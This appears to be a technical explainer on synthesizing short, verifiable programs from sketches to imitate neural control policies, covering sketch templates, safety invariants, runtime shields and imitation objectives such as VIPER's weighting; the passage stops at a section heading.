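# Synthesizing simple programs from sketches to imitate a neural control policy

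## What the method takes in and what it produces

Program synthesis from a sketch turns a trained neural network that controls a machine into a short, readable program. An engineer outlines the program but leaves some of its numbers blank, and a search procedure fills them in so that the program acts as much like the network as possible. The technique draws on program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a specification, and on reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used it to write programs that drive a simulated racing car. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, used it to write programs whose safety they could prove.

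### A pendulum and its network

A control policy is a rule that gives an action for every state of a machine. The standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright on a pivot. Its state is a pair of numbers, the angle η from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and its action is a single number a, the torque that the motor applies. A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals (every 0.01 seconds in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues), picks a torque, and holds it until the next reading. If the laws of motion give the rate of change of the state s as f(s, a), a simulator can approximate the state one interval t later by

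s′ = s + f(s, a) · t

Repeating this step from an initial state gives a *rollout*, one simulated run of the machine. A controller's *return* is the total reward it collects over a rollout.

In a neural control policy, a network computes the action. The pendulum network in these experiments has two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, with about 49,000 weights and biases in total. Training adjusted these numbers to increase the return, and none of them has a meaning on its own that an engineer could state. The synthesis procedure never uses them directly. It treats the network as an *oracle* that it can query for an action in any state.

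What comes out at the other end, in the simplest pendulum case, is this:

```
def P(η, ω): return −12.05η − 5.87ω
```

This formula is a *program* in the field's sense, a deterministic rule in readable code that maps a state, or a short history of states, to an action. At η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2 it returns about −2.38, so a pendulum that leans right and is still moving right gets a push to the left. One formula was enough when failure meant tipping past 90°. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit on the angle to 23°, their search produced three such formulas and a set of *guards*, which are conditions on the state that determine which formula applies.

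### Why the network resists proof

Suppose the pendulum can start with η and ω each anywhere between −20° and 20°, and a state is unsafe if either value is outside −90° to 90°. The engineer wants to know that no rollout of any length leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. Simulation can't settle this, because there are infinitely many initial states and a run of 5,000 steps covers only 50 seconds.

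The difficulty is that the controller and machine form a *closed loop*, in which each action changes the next state and so the controller's next input. A tool that examines the network alone might show that the torque stays within certain limits over some region of states, but not where the pendulum goes. Even that is hard to show. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) classifies the reachability problem for a bare network as NP-complete, which means it has no known fast general algorithm. Following the loop means computing a set that covers every state the pendulum could occupy after one step, then after two, and so on. The approximation errors in these sets compound, which is why, according to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, verifiers of this type work only over finite horizons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a fixed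 number of steps T in its definition of the system under verification.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every machine controlled by a network with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs), which states the machine can reach. This holds even when the machine is trivial. Because the network receives the results of its own outputs as new inputs, the loop can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation.

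A theorem about all networks doesn't rule out a proof for one of them. The usual way to prove safety over unlimited time is to find an *inductive invariant*: a set of states that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and can't be left by the closed loop once it has entered. Checking the last condition takes only one step from each state in the set, because if no single step leaves the set, no sequence of steps can. As of 2026, such guarantees are possible for some neural controllers too, and *Vancomycert* describes ways of getting them. One of these, VerSAILLE, starts from a range of control actions already proved safe for all time and then verifies that the network stays within that range. It was tested on airborne collision avoidance. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reported that the network verifiers of the day were ineffective for an infinite horizon with complex dynamics.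 They conjectured that a safety proof would be easier to construct with a simple program in the loop. If the program and the equations of motion are polynomials, the conditions on the invariant are polynomial inequalities, for which solvers exist.

### Where sketches come from

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a sketch as a partial program in which the programmer marks the missing pieces with `??`. Its smallest example contains the line `y = x * ??` and the assertion that `y` equals `x + x`, and the synthesizer replaces the hole with 2. In a more useful example, the programmer wants to isolate the lowest 0-bit of a binary word. She remembers that the trick has the form `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)` but has forgotten the constants, so she also writes a slow, obvious loop that does the same job, as a reference implementation. The synthesizer finds in less than a second that 0 and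 1 make the sketch agree with the loop.

The search uses *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). The synthesizer proposes constants that work on a small set of inputs, and a checker looks for an input on which they fail. Any such input is added to the set before the next proposal. A few well-chosen inputs are often enough to determine the constants. For a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesizer recovered more than 1,024 integer constants after analyzing only 600 candidates.

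*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) states the general problem independently of any programming language. The user supplies a background theory (such as integer arithmetic), a logical formula that the unknown function must satisfy, and a grammar of permitted expressions. The task is to find an expression in the grammar that makes the formula true for all inputs. In one example, the function must satisfy f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. No solution exists if the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, but adding conditionals permits the solution "if x ≥ y then x, else y". Similarly, when the goal is to imitate a neural oracle, a poor sketch can rule out every good program, however good the search is.

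In all of this, a candidate is either right or wrong, but imitation needs a specification that allows for degrees of correctness. Although a neural oracle resembles a reference implementation, a formula with two unknown numbers can't be expected to agree with a network with 49,000 parameters in every state. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama had already asked for synthesizers that could optimize for speed, or for how evenly a hash function spreads its keys, as well as for correctness. In 2010, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama applied this kind of optimization to control software in *Smooth Interpretation*, filling in the unknown parameters of a gear shift, a thermostat and a wheel controller so that the resulting behavior came as close as possible to what the designer had specified.

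*Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama, 2014) is the direct forerunner of the formal problem below. It minimized a program's expected error while requiring the program to satisfy an assertion with at least a stated probability. On a thermostat and an aircraft controller, pursuing both goals at once worked better than pursuing them one after the other. The designer still had to specify the ideal behavior, which a trained network could supply from 2018 on.

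For control, then, a *sketch* is a program template or restricted grammar whose unknown parts the search must fill in, and the *parameters*, written θ, are the unknown real numbers in it. The pendulum's sketch, as Zhu and colleagues print it, is one line:

```
def P[θ1, θ2](η, ω): return θ1η + θ2ω
```

### The inputs and the formal problem

| What the user supplies | In the pendulum example | What it is for |
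|---|---|---|
| An oracle that answers queries | The trained network, which maps (η, ω) to a torque | Provides the actions to imitate |
| A simulator or equations of motion | A differential equation with the rod's mass and length | Produces rollouts; a proof needs the equations themselves |
| Initial states and unsafe states | Both values within ±20°; either value outside ±90° | Fix what a safety proof has to establish |
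| A sketch | θ1η + θ2ω | Limits the programs that the search considers |

A user who only wants a readable imitation needs a simulator but doesn't have to specify unsafe states. Proving the program safe requires both the unsafe states and the equations that govern the system. Zhu and colleagues note that existing algorithms can infer unknown equations from experiments, though the proof then depends on the accuracy of the inferred equations. Their framework also accepts bounded disturbances, which represent the curvature of the road in a lane-keeping example.

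With these inputs they state the problem as follows:

P* = arg max { d(π, P, C) : P ∈ Safe(C, ⟦H⟧) }

Here π is the oracle. C is the environment context, which consists of the possible states and actions, the initial and unsafe states, and the rule that takes one state to the next, with a place left open for the controller. Filling that place with a program P gives the closed loop C[P]. ⟦H⟧ is the set of programs that the sketch allows, and Safe(C, ⟦H⟧) is the subset whose closed loops a formal verifier can prove safe. The function d measures how close a program's actions are to the oracle's, and P* is the provably safe program in the sketch that comes closest.

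Zhu and colleagues maximize d because it measures closeness. An equivalent approach is to minimize an *imitation objective*, a function that increases as the program's actions diverge from the oracle's. The actions are compared on a collection of states, and the *state distribution* is how often each state occurs in that collection. *Fidelity* is how closely the program's actions match the oracle's on a stated state distribution. The distribution must be stated because a program can match the oracle very well on one collection of states and badly on another.

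Safety is a constraint in this formula, so a safe program is chosen over an unsafe one even if the unsafe one imitates the oracle far better. The algorithm only approximates this formula. It scores candidates on sampled rollouts, with a large penalty for every unsafe state, and tries to prove safety afterwards. The search can also stop at a local optimum. Any program the algorithm returns is safe and resembles the oracle, but it is not guaranteed to be the closest safe program.

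### Two systems with different aims

Verma and colleagues wanted to replace the network with a policy written in a high-level language that people could read. They let the language and the sketch together define what counts as readable. Their formal problem is to find the program in the sketch with the highest expected return, and it doesn't involve an oracle. Their algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search, uses one because the return can vary irregularly as the program changes, and distance from a good network is easier to use as a guide for the search. They also proved some properties of the finished programs, for example that the acceleration command changes by less than a stated amount when the engine-speed readings hardly change. These properties describe the program's outputs and don't show that the car stays on the track.

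Zhu and colleagues kept the network and used the program as a *shield*. At each step, the shield predicts the state the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the program's inductive invariant, the network's action goes ahead; if not, the program's action replaces it. The shield is necessary because a proof about the program doesn't transfer to the network, which may take actions the program never would. With the network still in use, the program also doesn't have to perform as well. They cite robot experiments in which a linear policy could make the robot stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. Such a program could still be a sound fallback for a network that walks.

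Imitation errors therefore affect the two systems differently. The *distillation gap* is the return or task performance lost when the program replaces the oracle, and a replacement incurs this loss in full because the program is always in control. A shield's program acts only occasionally, but Zhu and colleagues expect it to interrupt the oracle less often if it resembles the oracle, so close imitation is still useful.

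Zhu and colleagues tried using reinforcement learning to set the two numbers of the pendulum sketch directly, without training a network first, while requiring the torque to stay between −1 and 1. This failed despite many attempts to tune the learning rates and rewards. With the network as oracle, they quickly found a linear program that met the requirement. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from one system, but it fits the reason Verma and colleagues give for using an oracle.

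### The procedure

Both systems follow roughly the same loop, though they fill in its steps differently.

1. Write a sketch that fixes which inputs the program may read and what form its formulas may take.
2. Choose the imitation objective.
3. Run a controller in the simulator, record the states that it visits, and ask the oracle for its action in each of them. Both systems run the current program here, so that the record includes the states to which the program's own mistakes lead. (Verma and colleagues begin with a run of the oracle.)
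4. Search for the values of θ that make the imitation objective smallest on the recorded states.
5. If one formula isn't enough, change the structure, either by adding guards and further formulas or by trying other templates that the sketch permits.
6. Decide whether a simpler program would do nearly as well, and prefer it if so.
7. Check the result. Measure its return in simulation and, where the equations and the unsafe states are available, look for an inductive invariant. If the check fails, go back to step 3 with new states, or with a smaller region of initial states to cover.

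Verma and colleagues stop when another round no longer raises the return. Zhu and colleagues stop when every initial state lies in at least one of the invariants they have found. Their output is a list of formulas, each with an invariant that serves as its guard. Their loop is not guaranteed to finish, because the region around a difficult initial state can keep shrinking forever, but it did finish on all fifteen of their benchmarks.

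## Writing the sketch

Every later step is limited to the programs that the sketch allows. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this restriction as a way to compensate for the size of the search space. When Verma and colleagues left the sketch out of their racing experiments, the search found no program that could complete a lap. An engineer usually writes the sketch. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a coding agent writes it instead, and in *Code to Control* (2026), a language model supplies the structure and numerical optimization sets the parameters.

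The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of formulas. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, compared neural policies on Karel, a set of grid-world tasks in which earlier work had found that programs generalize better than networks. A network that saw the whole grid scored 1.00 on small mazes and 0.00 on a 100×100 maze. A simpler network, limited to sparse observations like those the programs use, scored 1.00 on both. A program may therefore generalize partly because it uses few inputs. In the racing simulator, the sketch allowed 29 sensors, and the acceleration program found by the search uses two.

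### Template families, from small to large

An affine template multiplies each state variable by a number, adds the results and adds a constant:

a = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θₙ₊₁

An affine template with n state variables has n + 1 parameters for each action. A linear template leaves out the constant. Each coefficient is a gain, the change in the action per unit change in one variable. In the pendulum formula −12.05η − 5.87ω, the first term acts like a spring that pulls the rod upright, and the second acts like friction. Zhu and colleagues used the affine template for all fifteen of their benchmarks. The largest has 18 variables, so no formula needed more than 19 parameters per action.

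Gains can be interpreted only together with the equations of motion. In the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a nonlinear spring with position x and velocity y, the acceleration is −0.6y − x − x³ + a. One formula that the search returned for the control input is a = 0.39x − 1.41y. It weakens the linear part of the spring, from −x to −0.61x, and more than triples the damping, from −0.6y to −2.01y. The positive coefficient on x can look like a mistake because it pushes the mass away from the origin, but the spring's pull toward the origin is stronger.

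A polynomial template adds powers and products of the variables up to some degree d. A cubic term lets the gain change with distance from the target, and a product such as x₁x₂ lets one variable set the gain on another. A full polynomial in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, the number of ways to divide d factors among the n variables and a placeholder for unused factors.

| State variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
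|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| 16 | 17 | 153 | 969 | 4,845 |

Fitting a polynomial takes little computation for a pendulum but a lot for a line of eight cars, which has sixteen variables and therefore many more monomials. An engineer who knows which interactions between variables matter can keep a few of the monomials and drop the rest.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control uses a short history in place of a single state. It works on the error, the difference between a fixed target ε and a sensor reading:

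a = c₁P + c₂I + c₃D

P is the latest error, I is the sum of recent errors, and D is the change in the error since the previous reading. The integral term builds up when a small error persists, and the derivative term slows an approach that is too fast. Verma and colleagues sum the errors over the last five readings, so their formula is an affine function of those readings in which the three oldest must share one weight. It has three parameters once the target is fixed, while an unrestricted affine function of the same readings would have six.

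For acceleration on the Aalborg track, the search set the gains to 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, with a target of 0.44 for the scaled engine speed. If the engine speed has held steady at 0.40, the command is about 0.16. If it has just risen to 0.40 from a steady 0.39, the command is about −0.33, so the program eases off well before the engine reaches the target.

A guarded program puts one of these formulas in each branch. The Aalborg program has two branches with identical gains. The target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the center line, on the simulator's scale of track position, and 0.40 otherwise. A program with k branches of affine formulas, separated by k − 1 affine inequalities, has (2k − 1)(n + 1) parameters for a single action. An oscillator controller in Wang and Zhu (2023) has nine parameters. Its action is 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35 when 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, and 11.01x₁ −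 13.50x₂ + 8.71 otherwise.

The two formulas need not agree where they meet. Near the boundary point x₁ = −0.147, x₂ = 0, the first gives an action of about −0.65 and the second about 7.09. A machine hovering around such a boundary would receive a rapidly switching command, so an engineer who cares about wear has to add a continuity condition or check for jumps afterwards.

If the action is a choice from a short list, each branch can return a constant. For Acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself upward, Verma and colleagues found a program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold and returns action 2 or action 0.

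### Two grammars compared

The two founding systems combine these pieces differently. In the table, h₁ to hₘ are the latest readings of m sensors.

| Part | Polynomial grammar (2019) | PID sketch (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The current state | The last five readings of each sensor |
| Formula | E ::= a constant, a variable, or a sum or product of expressions E | C ::= c₁P + c₂I + c₃D |
| Guard | φ ::= E ≤ 0 | B ::= c₀ + c₁h₁ + … + cₘhₘ > 0, or "B₁ and B₂", or "B₁ or B₂" |
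| Program | "return E", or "if φ then return E, else" another program | C, or "if B then" one program "else" another |

The polynomial grammar rules out memory, division, trigonometric functions and clipping. Each branch must return a formula directly, so the program is a flat list of cases. The user writes only the formula. The guards are the invariants from the safety proof, and they can be much larger than the formulas they select. In the pendulum program with the 23° limit, the three guards contain 39 printed numbers and the three formulas contain six, so an engineer can read the formulas at a glance but can hardly read the guards.

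The PID sketch allows memory and nested conditions, but no products of sensor readings. In every racing program that Verma and colleagues print, each formula also corrects one sensor toward one target. The steering gain therefore can't fall smoothly as the car speeds up, although conditions can approximate this in steps. Verma and colleagues call the target, ε, a known constant, but in the acceleration programs it varies by branch and by track (0.44 and 0.40 on Aalborg, 0.64 and 0.60 on CG-Speedway-1), so it is one more number to choose.

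Neither grammar suits a task with phases. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a program from 2020 for leaving a tight parking space. The car drives forward and left until it is too close to the car in front, then backward and right, and repeats this until it is clear. The program stores its current mode, and the correct action at a given position can depend on that mode. A sketch for such a task needs a variable for the mode and conditions for changing it.

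### What the proof requires of the template

If the program only has to be readable, the engineer can add any function that a reader would understand. A safety proof restricts this choice. Zhu and colleagues look for an inductive invariant of the form E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial with unknown coefficients, so the invariant has its own sketch. To meet the three conditions on an invariant, E must be positive on every unsafe state, must not be positive on any initial state, and must not increase in any step of the closed loop. Substituting the next state, s + f(s, P(s)) · t, into E turns the last condition into a polynomial inequality, provided f and P are also polynomials.

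Two types of solver can handle such inequalities. *Sum-of-squares* methods prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Finding such a sum is a convex optimization problem. *Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers determine whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Zhu and colleagues used a sum-of-squares solver to find invariants and an SMT solver to check that they cover every initial state.

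Even among polynomials, a higher degree can greatly increase the computation needed for the proof. Suppose that the equations of motion are linear and E has degree 4. The inequality then has degree 4 with an affine program and degree 12 with a cubic one. For sixteen variables, the number of possible monomials rises from 4,845 to about 30 million. A cubic program does not raise the degree for the Duffing oscillator, because its equation of motion already contains x³ and the inequality has degree 12 even with an affine program.

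Other functions must be approximated. The pendulum's equation contains a sine, which Zhu and colleagues replaced with a Taylor expansion. The error grows with the angle. The cubic expansion η − η³/6 differs from sin η by about 0.02% at 23° and by 7.5% at 90°. A proof about the polynomial model applies to the actual pendulum only if it allows for this difference, for example by treating it as a bounded disturbance.

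Solvers that require polynomial conditions can also handle some controllers that aren't polynomials. *On the Design of Rational Polynomial State Feedback Controllers* (2025) concerns ratios of polynomials, and multiplying by a positive denominator turns an inequality between ratios back into one between polynomials. A ReLU unit, y = max(0, x), can be described by the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) applies sum-of-squares methods to networks directly. The remaining advantage of a small program is that it takes less computation to verify. Encoded this way, a program that clips its output at two limits needs two extra variables, and a network with 440 ReLU units needs 440.

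The program and the invariant have to fit each other, so it also makes sense to choose their templates together. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) goes further and searches for both sets of parameters at once, to find a controller and a certificate that satisfy the proof conditions in every state.

### Scaling, action limits and symmetry

The units of the inputs affect how hard an affine program is to find, though not which programs can be expressed. Zhu and colleagues' search adds random noise of the same typical size to every parameter. The pendulum's first gain is −12.05 with angles in radians but about −0.21 with angles in degrees, so a perturbation of 0.1 changes the first value by less than 1% and the second by almost half. The problem is greater when one input varies by thousandths and another by thousands. Powers add to it, because a reading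 of 100 becomes 100 million at degree 4. Scaling each input to lie between −1 and 1 keeps every monomial in that range, but the gains can still differ greatly in size. In the Aalborg program, which reads sensors already on such scales, the derivative gain is nearly 5,000 times the integral gain, partly because successive readings differ by so little.

A polynomial can output actions beyond a motor's limits. Verma and colleagues proved that their acceleration formula stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all inputs in the expected range, but noted that this bound has little use in the simulator, which clips the command anyway. A sketch can enforce a limit by including guards that return the maximum or minimum action when the formula would exceed it, or by restricting the gains. If each variable xᵢ stays within ±bᵢ, the largest action a linear formula can output is |θ₁|b₁ + … + |θₙ|bₙ. Over the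 pendulum's initial region of ±20°, the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω can output a torque of about 6.3. Keeping the torque within ±1 there requires the absolute values of the two gains to add up to at most 2.86, or less if the invariant extends beyond the initial region.

A template with no constant term always returns zero at the origin. Zhu and colleagues leave the constant out of their pendulum and Duffing sketches, which is right for these systems. For example, a motionless, upright pendulum needs no torque. Without a constant, a linear formula also gives opposite actions in opposite states, which suits a machine whose left and right sides are alike. A polynomial sketch has the same symmetry if it contains only odd-degree terms, which reduces a cubic in four variables from 35 parameters to 24. This restriction may even correct a slight asymmetry that the network acquired in training. Forcing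 the output to zero at the origin does harm when the machine needs a steady action at its target, as a hovering quadcopter needs constant thrust. Centering the inputs on their averages can accidentally cause the same problem, because the origin becomes the average state, which may not be the target.

### Signs that the sketch is wrong

If a sketch is too weak, the error stays high on the training states, whichever optimizer the engineer uses. This is easy to test for the templates above because, once the guards and targets are fixed, each formula is linear in its parameters, even if it is not linear in the state. Ordinary least squares then finds the exact parameters that minimize squared error on a fixed set of states, and any error that remains is due to the sketch.

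Suppose an oracle returns −5x clipped to the range from −1 to 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best linear formula is about −1.48x, with a root-mean-square error of 0.37. The best cubic reduces the error to 0.21. A program with three branches, two of them constant, reproduces the oracle exactly. Plotting the errors against x would suggest using branches, because the errors change direction sharply at ±0.2. A smooth curve would suggest adding a polynomial term instead, and errors that depend on earlier readings would suggest including a history of readings.

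Rajabpour and colleagues report that when an oracle can do more than the programs can express, the literature calls the difference the *representation gap*. An engineer can also narrow this gap by changing how the oracle is trained. PROPEL, a 2019 successor to Verma and colleagues' algorithm, trains the network so that it doesn't move too far from what a program can imitate.

Failed proofs are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues suggest that if their algorithm finds no proof even for a tiny region around an initial state, either the oracle is unsafe from that state or the sketch is not expressive enough. The invariant's template may also be the cause. For the pendulum, they found no adequate invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but verification with an invariant of degree 4 took 22.6 seconds. Raising the invariant's degree is therefore worth trying before changing the program.

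An overly rich sketch can also make a proof run out of time. For the platoon of eight cars, verification took 173 seconds at degree 2, 540 seconds at degree 4, and more than two hours at degree 8. A full degree-8 polynomial in sixteen variables has 735,471 coefficients. A large invariant is slow to use as a guard, too. In a self-driving benchmark, going from degree 4 to degree 8 raised the shield's running-time overhead from 7% to 27% and reduced its interventions by only 4%. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes programmatic shields as typically simple, and this overhead is a good reason to keep them simple.

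The other symptom of excess is that the coefficients change when the search starts from a different random seed. This happens when two terms have nearly the same effect. If a sensor reading changes slowly, the integral of the last five errors is about five times the latest error, so the data determine the combined gain c₁ + 5c₂ much better than either gain alone. Verma and colleagues' steering programs for two tracks have integral gains of 0.05 and 0.09, but their combined gains are 1.22 and 1.31. The acceleration programs have combined gains of about 4 and 26, so they behave differently. These programs come from different tracks with different oracles, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't test stability across seeds. Such a test should compare the programs' actions as well as their coefficients. If only the coefficients vary, the program may control the machine well, but an engineer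 shouldn't read much into any one coefficient.

### Learning a sketch from weak players

An engineer who doesn't know what structure to write might get it from examples. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, tested this in the dice game Can't Stop and the strategy game MicroRTS. Their method searches twice. The first search looks for programs that imitate a recorded player, and each time it finds a better imitator, it plays that program against a fixed opponent. The program that wins most often becomes the starting point of the second search, which scores programs only on winning. With simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones over time, the starting program has no marked holes. They call it a "soft sketch" because the search can replace any part of it but tends to keep the parts that work.

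In Can't Stop, one recorded player chose its moves at random and won about 2.8% of its games against a strong program written by earlier researchers. Using recordings of three games this player played against itself, the two-stage search produced programs that won 51.8% of their games against the same opponent, on average over 30 runs. Imitation alone reached 24.4%, and the same search without imitation stayed below 50%. Using recordings of a human who had beaten the opponent raised the result only to 55.5%.

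The random player is useful because it sometimes stops rolling, which makes its progress on the board permanent. To imitate that effect, a program needs a rule for when to stop, which requires a score summed over the player's markers. The second search can keep this structure and improve the scoring. Results were better when the first search compared board positions than when it compared individual moves, because a program that never stops agrees with a good player on most moves, so comparing moves rates it highly.

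In MicroRTS, Medeiros and colleagues recorded a player that had lost every match to the winner of the 2020 competition. Starting from those matches, the search that compared outcomes found programs that beat the winner in nearly all matches. On the two largest maps, none of the searches without a learned sketch found a program that beat the winner.

The learned sketches did not fully replace hand-written ones. In Can't Stop, the authors had already supplied the outline of the opponent's strategy, with two holes for the search to fill, and in both games they designed the language. The experiments also used discrete moves and no neural oracle. They suggest a way to find the structure of a controller with continuous actions, by first imitating roughly and then searching on the return, but they provide no evidence about how well the resulting gains would work.

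## Choosing the distance between program and network

Once the sketch is fixed, reducing the program's error in one state usually increases it in another. The imitation objective determines how the remaining error is distributed across states.

### Differences between actions

The simplest objective adds up the differences between the two actions over the recorded states:

Σ ‖P(s) − π(s)‖

For a single torque, ‖·‖ is the absolute value. Verma and colleagues minimize this sum. Another option is to square each difference before adding. Zhu and colleagues square the distance in their paper's overview but not in the section that defines the algorithm, so anyone who reimplements the method has to pick one. An error of 1 counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.1 with squaring, but only as much as ten without it, so the search is more likely to accept a program with a few large errors if the differences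 aren't squared. A third option is to minimize the largest error.

The clipped oracle from the previous section, −5x limited to between −1 and 1, shows how much the choice of distance matters for a linear formula when x is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Quantity to minimize | Best linear formula | Its largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | −1.41x | 0.72 |
| Sum of squared errors | −1.48x | 0.70 |
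| Largest error | −1.67x | 0.67 |

The gain changes by less than a fifth, and all three formulas fit badly. A different norm helps little when the sketch is the problem.

If the machine has several actions, the norm adds quantities in different units, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. Unless the engineer chooses weights for the actions, the choice of units sets their relative weights. For example, measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its contribution to a squared error by more than 3,000.

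When the actions come from a short list, the usual objective is to minimize the number of recorded states in which P(s) ≠ π(s). A network that outputs a probability for each action must first be made deterministic, normally by always taking the most probable action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which distills networks into Prolog rules, notes that this change alone can raise or lower the return, because the most probable action isn't always the most valuable one.

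### What a wrong action costs

Counting mismatches can select the wrong program. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove this with an example that amounts to a corridor. Suppose the corridor has 19 squares, with the start in the middle. A side exit one square from the left end leads to a prize of 30. The right end has a prize of 29.5 and the left end has nothing. Trying to move in a direction a square doesn't offer ends the run without a prize. The oracle walks left and takes the side exit. A program that always moves left agrees with the oracle on nine of its ten moves but misses the exit and earns 0, while one that always moves right agrees on one move in ten and earns 29.5.

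To account for lost return, let V(s) be the return from state s onward if the oracle makes every decision, and let Q(s, a) be the return if the machine first takes action a and the oracle makes every later decision. (In a run of fixed length, both also depend on the time left.) Then V(s) − Q(s, P(s)) is the return lost by letting the program make a single decision in s.

These costs add up to exactly the return that the program loses. Imagine a run in which the program makes the first t decisions and the oracle makes the rest. With t = 0 this is the oracle's own run, and when t reaches the length of the run it is the program's. Each time t increases by one, the program makes one more decision, in whatever state it has brought the machine to, and the expected return falls by the expected cost of that decision. Therefore

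J(π) − J(P) = E[ Σₜ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, P(sₜ)) ) ]

where J is the expected return and s₀, s₁, … are the states of the program's own run. Kakade and Langford published this result, the *performance difference lemma*, in 2002. In the corridor, the always-left program loses 30 on one decision. The always-right program loses nothing on its first eight decisions, because the oracle could still turn back in time, and 0.5 on the ninth.

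Bastani and colleagues built an approximation of this cost into VIPER, an algorithm that extracts decision trees (programs made entirely of nested tests) from a network. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

and draws training examples in proportion to it before running a standard tree learner. A state in which one bad action lets a pole fall gets a large weight, and a state in which all actions are about equally good gets almost none.

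Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, an imitation algorithm that also collects states by running the learner but counts all mismatches equally. On the Atari game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. They think the likely reason is that VIPER prioritizes critical states. The smaller trees were also faster to analyze. Checking how far the state could change before the action changed took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's perfect-scoring tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's.

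*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that these trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Weighting also can't make up for a poor sketch. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) observes that when a tree can't approximate the expert well, the extracted tree performs poorly.

VIPER's weight has its own weakness, because it treats every mistake as if the program had chosen the worst possible action, even if it chose the second best. In the corridor, every square where the oracle has a real choice offers some action that ends the run with nothing, so the weight is 30 in all of them and the weighted count still ranks the always-left program first. Bastani and colleagues accept this approximation because the exact loss, V(s) − Q(s, P(s)), is not convex in general, which makes it hard for many learning algorithms to minimize. A search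 that only needs to evaluate the objective for each candidate can use the exact loss.

When a network has no Q-function, as is the case for many, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. This reflects the network's confidence, which can be high even where the choice of action makes little difference. With a simulator, an engineer can estimate Q directly from its definition, by taking the program's action once and letting the network finish the run. This requires extra rollouts for every state, but it also works for continuous actions.

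### A bound based on the disagreements

The lemma also holds with the two controllers exchanged. The sum then runs over the states that the oracle visits, and the value of an action is the return from following the program afterwards. Garrido-Merchán uses this version to bound how much return a finished program can lose.

The study discounts future reward, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size, with γ = 0.99. Let ε be the share of the oracle's discounted state visits at which the program would act differently, and let R_max be the largest reward possible in one step. The standard worst-case bound on the lost return is

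2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 this bound equals 20,000 · R_max · ε. If the program disagrees with the network on one visit in a thousand, the bound allows a loss of 20 R_max. In a task with a single reward of R_max, no program can lose more than R_max, so the bound is vacuous.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in this argument, because losses add up over the run. The other comes from assuming that every disagreement costs as much as any action possibly could. Garrido-Merchán replaces that assumption with the actual figures:

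|J(π) − J(P)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d(s) · |A(s)|

The sum covers only the states where the program and the oracle disagree. d(s) is the share of the oracle's discounted visits that fall on s, and A(s) is the *advantage gap*, which is how much the return would change if the machine took the oracle's action once in s and then followed the program. If the two actions are equally good, the disagreement adds nothing to the bound.

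On a puzzle with a key, a locked door and 16,944 reachable states, this bound was smaller than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700, and it was informative in all fifteen training runs. Computing it exactly requires a complete model of the task and the program's value in every reachable state. The same calculations give both returns, and therefore the loss itself, so the bound is more useful for finding which disagreements reduce the return enough to be worth fixing. It is a poor objective for a search because the program's values have to be recomputed for every candidate, although the oracle's V and Q stay the same.

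### Why squared error works for continuous actions

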